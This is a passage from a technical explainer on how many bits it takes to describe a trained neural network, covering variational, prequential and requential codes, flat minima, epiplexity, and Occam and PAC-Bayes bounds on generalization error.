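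The variational code distinguishes learning from memorizing. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on digits with random labels, the total message length settled at the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model, and the divergence between Q and P fell to zero. With the true labels, about half of the message described the weights.

Why is the code so long? Blier and Ollivier start from an identity:

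variational length = Bayesian length + KL(Q‖exact posterior).

The Bayesian length is the number of bits needed to send the labels if the sender could average the predictions of all networks, weighted by the prior. The exact posterior is the prior updated on the labels by Bayes' rule. The code based on Q may be long because training doesn't find the best Q, or because even the best Q fits the exact posterior badly, as it treats the weights as independent Gaussians. The Bayesian length may also be large itself. The researchers doubt that the choice of prior matters much, since several Gaussian priors gave similar results, and they leave the question open.

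Symmetry makes the second explanation plausible. A Gaussian around one network leaves out the equivalent networks that have the same hidden units in a different order. For a layer of 512 units, spreading Q evenly over all the orderings would save about 3,900 bits. There is also evidence for the first explanation, since the optimizers that failed to find Shaw and colleagues' compressible hand-built transformer were minimizing a variational code with a flexible prior made of several Gaussians.

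The results of Havasi and colleagues suggest that Blier and Ollivier's figure of 22,200 bits for the digits partly reflects the technique used. Havasi and colleagues' smallest LeNet-5 takes about 12,000 bits. The whole message, network and labels together, is shorter than 22,200 bits unless the labels take more than about 0.17 bits each once the network is known, which would be a lot for a network with 1% error. The CIFAR-10 results don't suggest the same, since the accurate networks take over a million bits.

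### Flat minima and volume

A minimum is a point in the space of weights where the loss is lower than at all nearby points. It is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, so Q can be wide and the weights take fewer bits to send. If the loss rises steeply, the minimum is sharp and the weights need more precision. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) with the idea that flat minima generalize better, which they justified by description length.

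The size of the region gives the number of bits directly. If Q is simply the prior restricted to a region A, then

KL(Q‖P) = −log2 P(A),

so a region that holds a thousandth of the prior's probability costs about 10 bits. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated this probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model. The region consisted of networks whose predictions stayed within 0.01 nats of the original's, and the prior was the distribution that supplies the random starting weights. Their estimate was one in 10^360,000,000.

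That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. Ordinary storage takes only 32, so the estimate is far from tight as a code length. The method picks random directions, measures how far the parameters can move in each before the predictions change too much, raises each distance to the power of the number of parameters, and averages the results. With 31 million parameters, a direction that reaches 1% farther contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. A few rare directions therefore hold nearly all the volume, and random sampling misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimates by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

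Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. The estimated volume for Pythia shrank during training, as one would expect if the model was storing more information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 while rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. This classifier still fitted the training data, but it generalized worse than a normally trained copy and had a smaller final volume. They take this as support for the volume hypothesis, which holds that simple functions occupy more of the weight space and that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is roughly proportional to the region's size. The evidence is modest because it comes from one pair of networks and a rough estimator.

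Urdshals and colleagues proved that, for n training examples, there is a two-part code about λ log2 n bits longer than a code built on the true distribution, where λ is the learning coefficient. The proof relies on volume. Because n examples are too few to distinguish distributions that differ by less than about 1/n in KL divergence, the code doesn't need to specify the parameters more precisely than that. The region of parameters within that distance has a volume of about (1/n)^λ, which gives the λ log2 n bits. If every parameter had its own separate effect, λ would be half the number of parameters, and each would take ½ log2 n bits, or 7.8 bits for 50,000 examples. Redundancy among the parameters makes λ smaller. The theorem holds for large n and assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

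In Scherlis and Belrose's measurements, however, volume shrank as if there were no such redundancy, with an exponent of about half the number of parameters. They suspect the cause is their use of predictions instead of loss, or the Gaussian prior. The random directions may also be responsible. The measured change curves upward along nearly every straight line from a minimum, so the distance to the edge of the region grows with the square root of the allowed change. This gives the same exponent even if the region has many flat directions.

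### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues showed that flatness, as researchers usually measure it, can change while the function stays the same. For example, a network with two positive weights, a and b, might output a × max(0, b × x). If the output should be 1 when x is 1, the squared loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (a = 1, b = 1) and (a = 0.1, b = 10) compute the same function with zero loss, but the curvature in the steepest direction is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. In ReLU networks generally, scaling one layer up and the next one down can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either, because these equivalent settings extend without limit, and Dinh and colleagues proved that the region around every minimum has infinite volume.

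A code with a fixed prior avoids the infinity, since no region can have a probability above one. Scherlis and Belrose adopted a Gaussian prior partly for this reason, after finding that some pixels in their digit images were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value. Extreme rescaling also adds many bits under a Gaussian prior. With a standard normal prior, moving a weight's mean from zero to 10 adds 72 bits, while moving it to 1 adds 0.7. Dinh and colleagues note that KL divergence, unlike flatness, doesn't change when one rewrites the weights in new coordinates, provided P and Q both change with them. But two networks that compute the same function can still have different code lengths under the same prior, so the length depends on the particular weights as well as the function.

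Other researchers changed the measure of flatness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature along a is 2b², and multiplying it by a² gives 2 at both points. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) extends the approach to rescaling individual neurons.

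A sharpness measure may not predict generalization even if rescaling the weights leaves it unchanged. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on synthetic tasks, networks at both sharp and flat minima can generalize perfectly, and it proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function. A function with an intricate boundary between classes may need precise weights even when that boundary is correct. A sharp minimum rules out a short code based on adding noise to the weights, but the network may still have a short description of another kind.

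## Can a network be described by its training instead of its weights?

The architecture, starting weights, training program, random seed and training data together determine a network's final weights exactly. Anyone who has the first four can therefore rebuild the network from the data, so a code for the data is also a code for the network. The length of this code depends on how well the data compress, not directly on how many weights the network has. A partly trained network is also good at compressing the rest of its training data.

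### The prequential code

The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") grew out of work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. Take the earlier setting, in which the sender and receiver both have the training images and the sender has to transmit the labels. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the two also agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights, and the optimizer and its settings. They then proceed as follows:

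1. The sender encodes a first block of labels, giving every class the same probability.
2. The receiver decodes the block, and both train identical copies of the network on it.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the trained network's predictions. The receiver's copy makes the same predictions, so the receiver can decode it.
4. Both train again on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until no labels are left.

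Both computers end up with the same trained network without sending any weights. Blier and Ollivier note that any random choices during training must come from a shared seed. The two computers must also round numbers in the same way, or their copies of the network will diverge and decoding will fail.

The length of the message is

L = sum over i of −log2 p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i),

where p_(i−1) is the network trained on the examples before example i. Each term is the loss on a label that the network has not yet trained on, so the total is the area under the loss curve. Sending one label at a time would mean retraining the network for every label, which is why, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains, researchers work in blocks.

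Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels:

| Labels | Network trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.8 | 80 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.4 | 240 |

The whole message takes 540 bits instead of 1,000. After decoding it, the receiver can train on all 1,000 labels and obtain the final network.

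Blier and Ollivier measured this code on real image classifiers. With an eight-layer convolutional network, the 60,000 digit labels took 4,100 bits, or 0.07 bits each, and the final network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. With a VGG-type network, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits, or 0.91 bits each instead of 3.32, and the final network was 93.3% accurate. Both messages are shorter than the smallest networks that Havasi and colleagues coded by random draws, and both lead to more accurate networks. However, a prequential decoder needs all the images (154 MB for CIFAR-10, uncompressed) and must repeat the training, while Havasi and colleagues' decoder needs no training data.

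The message is short only if the network generalizes well at every stage, because each block of labels is encoded before the network trains on it. Memorizing doesn't help, so this code can't compress random labels either. Large networks also tend to predict poorly at first. In Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 experiment, the code needed fewer bits per label after about 1,000 images than the 3.32 required without a model, but its total length stayed greater until about 5,000. Switching between models, or even between copies of one model trained for different lengths of time, shortened the message further.

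### How much of the message describes the network?

The 540 bits give the receiver both the labels and the network. To estimate the network's share, researchers usually subtract the number of bits needed to send the same labels if the receiver already had the final network. If that number is 350, the estimate for the network is 190 bits. This estimate is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss, here 0.35 bits per label.

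But 190 bits is not the length of any code for the network. Yang and colleagues point out that every bit of the message encodes a label. The first 190 bits would give the receiver about 217 labels, and training on those would produce a different and probably worse network. Qiu and colleagues call the subtraction a heuristic because it provides no way to compress or decode the network.

The usual justification is an identity about shortest descriptions, which holds up to small terms:

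K(network) = K(network and labels) − K(labels, given the network).

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give two reasons this doesn't make the estimate a valid bound. First, the two code lengths are only upper bounds on the two complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. For example, if the shortest description of the network and labels together takes 520 bits, and the shortest description of the labels given the network takes 250, then the network needs 270 bits, not 190. Second, the identity guarantees only that a short program exists, and that program might run far longer than the training did. They still recommend the subtraction for rough comparisons, because it needs only the loss curve from an existing training run. Yang and colleagues have since proved that, under a condition they cannot check directly, the average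 difference is at least as large as one particular description length of the weights.

The result also depends on which loss one subtracts. A network that has memorized its training labels needs almost no bits to encode them, so nearly the whole message counts as information in the weights, even if the labels are random. Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss on new data instead. For n training labels, their excess description length is

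EDL = prequential length − n × the final network's average loss on new data.

If the final network in the example needs 0.38 bits for each new label, the EDL is 540 − 380 = 160 bits. Donoway and colleagues expect a value near zero for random labels, because training can't help predict new random labels. But a network that memorizes random labels may become confident in wrong answers on new data, which raises the subtracted term and can make the EDL negative. They interpret a negative average as a sign that training made generalization worse.

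They designed the measure for fine-tuning, where it is often unclear whether a model has learned a new skill or already had it in a form that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. They argue that the two cases should show different patterns as the training data grows, since a few examples may be enough to bring out an existing skill. The paper supports this with theorems and toy models and leaves experiments to a companion paper. The EDL also depends on the training algorithm. For instance, a higher learning rate might worsen the early predictions but lead to a better final network. Learning the required answer format can also distort the measurement, so they recommend counting only the tokens of the answer.

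### Requential coding

A language model learns to predict the text itself, so a prequential code has to transmit all of that text. Qiu and colleagues write the expected length as

sum over steps t of [ H(X_t) + KL(P*‖P_t) ],

where H(X_t) is the entropy of the batch of text at step t, P* is the true distribution of the text, and P_t is the model at that step. Even a perfect model would leave the first term. At 5 bits per token, for example, 2 billion tokens take 10 billion bits, about three times as many as 100 million weights stored at 32 bits each.

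Most of these bits record which particular text happened to come up in training, although another sample of the same kind of text would have served as well. Requential coding avoids most of them by letting any suitable batch do. It involves two networks. The student is the network that the code describes. The teacher is usually a network with the same architecture and starting weights that trains on real data. The sender and receiver both have the untrained student and a random seed, but only the sender has the teacher. Each training step works as follows:

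1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from its own predictions. The seed determines the list, so the receiver can generate the same one.
2. The sender uses the teacher to select a candidate by relative entropy coding, which makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender records the candidate's number, which takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
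4. The receiver regenerates the batch from its number, and both train their copies of the student on it.

The finished file contains only the recorded numbers, and the receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data to decode it.

A small example shows why the file can be so short. Suppose the next token is either A or B, and the student gives A a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives it 0.6. Sending a particular token with the student's code takes 1 bit. Selecting a random draw from the teacher takes, on average,

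0.6 × log2(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits.

Each message also has an overhead of up to 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, so coding many tokens in one message saves bits. If each of the 524,288 tokens in a batch contributed 0.029 bits, the batch would take about 15,200 bits and the overhead would add at most 33. The total description length depends on how much the teacher and student disagree during training, not directly on the number of weights.

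The teacher must perform better than the student to be useful, but any disagreement between them lengthens the code. Qiu and colleagues reduce the disagreement in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that the code would otherwise have to record. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's current weights and train it on real data until it returns to its earlier loss. The student's training pauses during this time, so retraining the teacher adds no bits. The new teacher performs as well as the old one but typically disagrees less with the student.

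### How short are requential codes?

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. The three datasets were web text split into characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and small grayscale images coded pixel by pixel. The requential code took between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. Its total length was below 4 bits per parameter on all three datasets, and far below on the character text and images. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, and even the subtraction estimate was well above the requential length.

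Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the parameter count grew by about two orders of magnitude. The networks ranged from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on character text and images, and the largest had a billion on ordinary tokens. For each dataset, Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of the smallest network and measured how many bits each of the others had used when it reached that loss. Larger networks learn more from each token, so they reach that loss in fewer steps. Further training adds bits, so a large network doesn't necessarily have a shorter code at the end of its training.

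Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, gave a similar result. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight networks of 77 million parameters each on the same selected batches, so a single file described them all. Ensembles with more networks needed fewer bits to match the final loss of one network. Part of the advantage of large networks and ensembles comes from the extra computation used to decode them, and Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that smaller networks would also compress further with more computation.

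With compute-optimal training, at 20 tokens per parameter, the code used roughly 1 bit per parameter, and less in larger networks. Qiu and colleagues also use these code lengths to bound a language model's error on new text.

The same code can rank datasets by how much a network learns from them. After one pass through 5 billion tokens, networks trained on random or trivially repeating strings had very short codes. Those trained on images had much longer codes, and those trained on text had the longest. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it also counts the unpredictable part of the data.

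### What requential coding leaves out

Requential coding describes the student exactly, but not the teacher. Compressing an ordinarily trained network therefore requires using it as the teacher and accepting a student with somewhat different predictions. Quantization also changes the predictions, but it can start from the finished weights, while requential coding needs a new training run. Qiu and colleagues calculate that measuring the code length takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found an earlier version of the method typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding, because the teacher has to keep generating text.

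Producing the file is much harder than measuring its length. No computer could finish the relative entropy coding search for a batch of 15,200 bits, and splitting the batch into smaller blocks adds overhead. Qiu and colleagues therefore never produced the files. They sampled each batch directly from the teacher, since this trains the student in the same way, and added up the KL divergences. They also proved that a real file's length would stay close to this sum, and estimated the deviation at under 1% for one 100-million-parameter network. The proof shows that a short code exists, which is enough to bound a network's complexity, but it doesn't provide a practical way to store the network. Decoding such a file would take about as long as ordinary training.

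The code also never gets shorter as training continues. If the student learns something early and later forgets it, the bits that conveyed it stay in the file. The length can therefore overstate how much information the final network contains. Qiu and colleagues leave open how to remove the forgotten part.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use codes of this kind to define how much structure a dataset holds for a learner with limited computation. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

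|P| + the average of log2 (1/P(X)).

The length of that program, |P|, is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable within the time limit. Their sum is the length of a two-part code with a limit on running time.

The time limit changes the answer for data that only look random. The output of a pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but if the generator is cryptographically secure, no fast program can predict it without the seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that such data have almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

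They also trained transformers to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells updated step by step by a simple rule. One rule produced patterns with little epiplexity or entropy, which the networks learned quickly. Another produced output that looked random, with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A third produced a mixture of the two, and its epiplexity was high because the networks kept learning from it for a long time. All three rules are about equally short, so the length of the program that generates the data is a poor guide to how much a network can learn from them.

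Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity for a given amount of computation, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

High epiplexity means that a network learns a lot, but what it learns may not help with a particular task. In one of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, networks were trained on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Placing it first gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, those networks were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) examines the case where one dataset scores higher on total structure but another leads to better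 accuracy on a specific new task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) still uses epiplexity to choose training data. It replaces the final loss in the subtraction with the current loss, so that data can be chosen during training.

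## How does a short description become a guarantee about unseen data?

Quantization, random draws and replayed training all lead to a number of bits, L, for one trained network. From that number and the size of the training set, one can prove an upper limit on the network's error on new data. The simplest result of this kind is the Occam bound, named after William of Ockham, the medieval logician associated with a preference for simple explanations. Qiu and colleagues use it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

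R ≤ R̂ + sqrt((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

R is the population risk, R̂ is the empirical risk, n is the number of training examples and L is the network's length in a prefix-free code. The loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The probability is over the draw of the training set, so δ is the chance of drawing a set so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. The proof starts with one network and then extends the result to all of them.

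### One network, fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a network before seeing any data and tests it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its expected loss R exceeds its average loss R̂ on those examples by more than s is at most e^(−2ns²).

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives this from the fact that, for bounded losses and any t > 0, the average of e^(tn(R − R̂)) over all possible training sets is at most e^(nt²/8). Whenever R − R̂ exceeds s, that exponential exceeds e^(tns). A positive quantity with average A exceeds B with probability at most A/B, so R − R̂ exceeds s with probability at most e^(nt²/8 − nts). Choosing t = 4s minimizes this bound, giving e^(−2ns²).

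Calling this chance ε and solving for s gives

R ≤ R̂ + sqrt(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − ε. For 60,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the last term is half a percentage point.

A trained network doesn't qualify, because training uses the examples to choose it. Suppose the labels are ten coin tosses, and each of 1,024 networks gives a different one of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers. A network picked before the tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. But one of the networks is certain to match, and picking it after the tosses gives an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of 50%.

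### A share of the failure probability for every network

We can fix this by making the inequality hold for all networks at once, with each network given its own allowed failure probability, ε = δ × 2^(−L). A network with a 10-bit codeword, for example, gets δ/1,024. Since ln(1/ε) is then L ln 2 + ln(1/δ), Hoeffding's inequality for each network becomes the Occam bound.

The chance that the inequality fails for at least one network is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. This step is called the union bound. The sum is

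δ × (sum of 2^(−L)) ≤ δ,

because the Kraft inequality limits the sum of 2^(−L) to one. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every network that the code can describe. Training can then pick any of them, by any method and after any amount of searching.

If the code gives all of M networks the same length, log2 M bits, then L ln 2 equals ln M, and the result is the classical bound for a finite set of predictors. Unequal lengths allow the set to be infinite. Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 5* considers the class of all Python programs, which has infinite capacity in the classical sense. Each program has a bound on the gap that depends on its own length, though no single bound covers the whole class. Description length therefore avoids the problem with the two Inception networks, where a bound for the whole architecture had to allow for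 its worst network.

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) has a looser version of the bound, with L + ln(2/δ) in place of L ln 2 + ln(1/δ). It also points out that the bound doesn't help find a good short program. An exhaustive search for the best program of at most 1,000 bits would have to try about 2^1,000 programs.

### How many bits can a network afford?

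Take n = 60,000, the size of the handwritten-digit training set, and δ = 0.05. A gap of 10 percentage points allows

2 × 60,000 × 0.1² = 1,200 nats.

The ln(1/δ) term takes up about 3 of these nats, leaving 1,197 nats, or about 1,727 bits (216 bytes), to describe the whole network. Halving the gap from 10 points to 5 divides the allowance by roughly four, to 429 bits. Greater confidence takes very few bits. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million reduces the allowance for a 10-point gap from 1,727 bits to 1,711.

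The million-weight network from the earlier example, pruned and quantized to 109 kB, has a penalty of about 2.2, so the bound limits its error to 220%, which is vacuous. The penalty passes 100% at about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example, and even the smallest Deep Compression network has a longer description than that. The smallest LeNet-5 that Havasi and colleagues coded by random draws takes about 12,000 bits, which would mean a penalty of 26 percentage points.

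### From one network to a distribution

The bits-back argument shortened the description by letting any of many similar networks do. A PAC-Bayes bound turns that saving into a better guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester proved the best-known version in 1999. As Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) state it in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

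R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

for every posterior Q at once, with the divergence in nats. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the average population and empirical risks of networks drawn from Q, and P is the prior. If Q always yields the same network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is L ln 2 for the code that corresponds to P. The Occam bound is therefore nearly a special case. The additional terms are small: for a 10-point gap, 1,708 bits are available instead of 1,727. Alquier quotes the 1999 theorem with somewhat larger terms, which would leave 1,676.

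A sum over networks no longer works when there are infinitely many, so the proof replaces it with an average over the prior. Hoeffding's result limits the average of e^(λ(R − R̂)) over training sets for each network, and therefore also its average over networks drawn from P. A standard inequality then moves from P to any other distribution Q:

λ × (R(Q) − R̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^(λ(R − R̂)) over P).

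The divergence thus accounts for averaging over Q when the probability argument applies to P. The best λ depends on Q, which isn't known in advance, so McAllester's bound includes additional terms that remove the need to choose λ.

In the bits-back example, a thousand weights with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, under a standard normal prior, have a divergence of about 2,800 bits and a penalty of about 13 points. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 lowers the divergence to 640 bits and the penalty to about 6 points. The wider distribution is better only if the added noise raises the training error by less than this 7-point reduction in the penalty.

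The guarantee covers a predictor that draws a new network from Q for every input. It limits the average risk over Q, so individual networks can be worse. If the average is 5%, networks with a risk of 10% or more can make up at most half of Q. Alquier also gives a bound for a single draw, which replaces the divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the network h that was drawn. Its failure probability accounts for both an unlucky draw and an unlucky training set. People often use the network at the center of Q, although neither bound directly covers it. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, notes this practice for linear classifiers.

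### Sharper bounds for low error

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin at every level of error, but test results vary less when mistakes are rare. The clearest case is a network that makes no training errors at all. If its true error is R, it gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − R)^n. Allowing this the same share of the failure probability, δ × 2^(−L), gives

R ≤ 1 − exp(−(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n).

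With 60,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Description length | Hoeffding-based bound on error | Bound that uses the zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,727 bits | 10% | 2.0% |
| 12,000 bits | 26% | 13% |
| 173,000 bits | 100% | 86% |
| 869,000 bits | 224% | 99.996% |

The second bound never exceeds 100%, though a limit of 99.996% is no more useful than one of 224%.

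For other training errors, the corresponding bound is

kl(R̂‖R) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities q and p. One solves numerically for the largest R that satisfies it. With a description of 1,727 bits and a training error of 1%, the limit is 4.4% instead of 11%. With a training error of 30%, it is 39.6% instead of 40%, so the improvement nearly disappears.

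John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the PAC-Bayes version, in which KL(Q‖P) replaces L ln 2 and a small term grows with the logarithm of n. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) shows that McAllester's type of bound follows from it because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)². *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) points out that when the empirical risk is zero, the Langford–Seeger bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n and McAllester's only to 1/√n. If the divergence stays the same, a hundred times as much data therefore makes the first bound about a hundred times smaller and the second ten times smaller.

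Olivier Catoni's bound has similar advantages and gives the limit on R(Q) directly:

R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−a × R̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n)) / (1 − exp(−a)).

Here a is a positive number fixed before seeing the data. To choose among k values afterwards, one replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) proves a version that holds for all values at once, which also adds a small logarithmic term. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) uses Catoni's bound because it is much tighter when the divergence is large compared with n, as it usually is for neural networks.

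### The universal prior

To make a compressed file of l bits a codeword in a prefix-free code, one also has to tell the decoder where the file ends. Sending the length first takes about 2 log2 l bits, or 21 bits for a file of 1,700 bits. Zhou and colleagues use a cruder method. They assume that no network will take more than 2^72 bits and treat all lengths up to that limit as equally likely, which adds 72 bits whatever the size of the file.

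Lotfi and colleagues start instead from the universal prior, in which a network h has a probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)). K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, counting only programs that mark their own end. The bound needs only an upper limit on K(h), and a compressed file of l bits gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ l ln 2 + 2 ln l

for a single network, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. A better compressor makes the bound tighter without changing the prior. If someone invents the decompression program after seeing the data, its length has to count too. A program fixed beforehand can be left out, and this is what Lotfi and colleagues do.

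### Why not give the network a one-bit code?

Any code is allowed, so any network could have the one-bit codeword "0". With 60,000 examples, its penalty would be 0.55 percentage points. The bound is valid if someone assigns the codeword before seeing the data, because this amounts to guessing a network and then testing it. A network guessed in advance would probably get about 90% of the digits wrong, and the bound would correctly limit its error to about 90.6%.

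Assigning the codeword "0" to whatever network comes out of training would break the guarantee. If any of M networks could receive that codeword, depending on the data, the union bound must allow each one the failure probability of a one-bit network, δ/2. The total is Mδ/2, which exceeds δ when M is greater than two. Choosing the codeword after training doesn't help under the universal prior either, because a decoder that turns "0" into the trained network has to contain that network and is therefore at least about as long as the network's shortest description.

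Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David raise this objection themselves, noting that a hypothesis can be short in one language and long in another. They answer that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses" and that what matters is choosing the language before seeing the data. Choosing a language is a weak commitment spread over many hypotheses. The theorem therefore gives a tighter bound when the language chosen in advance has short descriptions for networks that turn out to fit the data, but it doesn't show that simple networks are more likely to be right. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that learning guarantees are relative to the chosen model, so prior knowledge limits how far they can justify a preference for simplicity.

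### What else the guarantee requires

The training examples have to be independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee covers only new draws from that distribution. If 60,000 images were 10,000 digits photographed six times each, the proof would hold only with n = 10,000, and the penalty would be about 2.4 times larger. The guarantee for a network trained on clean scans does not extend to blurred ones. Words in a text depend on one another, so language models need a different version of the argument.

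The loss must also have a limited range. If it runs from 0 to Δ, the penalty in the Occam bound is Δ times as large as for a loss between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because a network can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. McAllester suggests capping such losses at a chosen maximum. The bound then applies to the capped loss, which depends on the maximum chosen.

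Tuning adds bits to the description whenever it changes how the decoder works. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 random seeds for the matrix in random-subspace training and keeps the best one. Recording that seed takes 10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues tuned the number of trained dimensions, the number of quantization levels, the initial values of those levels and a learning rate. These settings had 720 combinations, so recording the choice takes less than 10 bits. The researchers count the learning rate even though the decoder doesn't need it, which makes their total slightly larger than necessary. These bits are few compared with those for the weights, but the proof fails without them. If someone chose the architecture because it did well on the training examples, that choice must be counted too.

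Finally, L and R̂ must belong to the same network. If quantization changes the predictions, both the training error and the guarantee apply to the quantized network. In requential coding, they apply to the student, not the teacher. Extending the guarantee to the original network requires a further argument, because a compressed network that agrees with the original on nearly all training images may disagree with it more often on new ones. Lotfi and colleagues list this as an open question for their own bounds. Lossless coding avoids the problem, but at about 11 bits per weight, the descriptions of language models are still very long.

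### Starting from a pretrained network

A prior chosen before seeing the data can still contain a great deal of knowledge. If it includes a public pretrained network, L is only the number of bits needed to describe the changes from fine-tuning, however many weights the network has. With 60,000 new examples, changes that take 1,727 bits to describe have a penalty of 10 percentage points, the same as a complete network described in 1,727 bits.

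Such a bound covers the fine-tuned network's error on the new task. It doesn't limit the error on the original task or account for what the network learned there, as Lotfi and colleagues emphasize. The pretraining data must also exclude the examples used in the bound, because otherwise the prior depends on them. This can be hard to check for a model trained on large parts of the web.

Researchers sometimes create the same situation with a single dataset. They train a prior on one part and compute the bound on the rest, where n is the number of examples in that second part. This can give much lower limits, but nearly all the learning can happen while training the prior, which the bound doesn't explain. When Lotfi and colleagues tuned such bounds, the best ones came from networks that didn't change at all after training on the first part. The description of the change was then almost empty,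 so the bound was essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to a held-out test set.

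## How tight are the guarantees for image classifiers?

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They trained a network with 471,000 weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to classify each digit as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9.

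They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution, as Hinton and van Camp had done, and spent another 200,000 training steps adjusting the means and standard deviations to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. They centered the prior, also Gaussian, on the network's random starting weights instead of on zero, so a weight that training hardly moved adds few bits.

The noisy network misclassified 2.8% of the training images and 3.4% of new images, compared with 0.1% and 1.8% for the original. Its divergence from the prior was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits (0.016 bits per weight). The bound on its error was 16.1%, while the simpler square-root form would have given nearly 25%. Five other networks, with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, had bounds of 17% to 22%.

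For random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be, but the divergence was oddly large at about 290,000 bits, since 55,000 binary labels carry only 55,000 bits. A posterior equal to the prior would have had zero divergence and a training error of about 50%. The optimizer therefore did not find a much shorter description that was available here, and it may also have failed to find shorter ones for the true labels.

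### Layers that damp noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, looked for the property that makes trained networks compressible. They injected Gaussian noise, at 10% of the size of the layer's input, into one layer of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise shrank quickly as it passed through the later layers, because noise spreads evenly over all directions while a trained layer mainly amplifies the few that carry the signal. Older bounds assumed that every layer magnifies an error as much as it can, and multiplied these worst cases together.

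They used this stability to compress each layer's weight matrix A:

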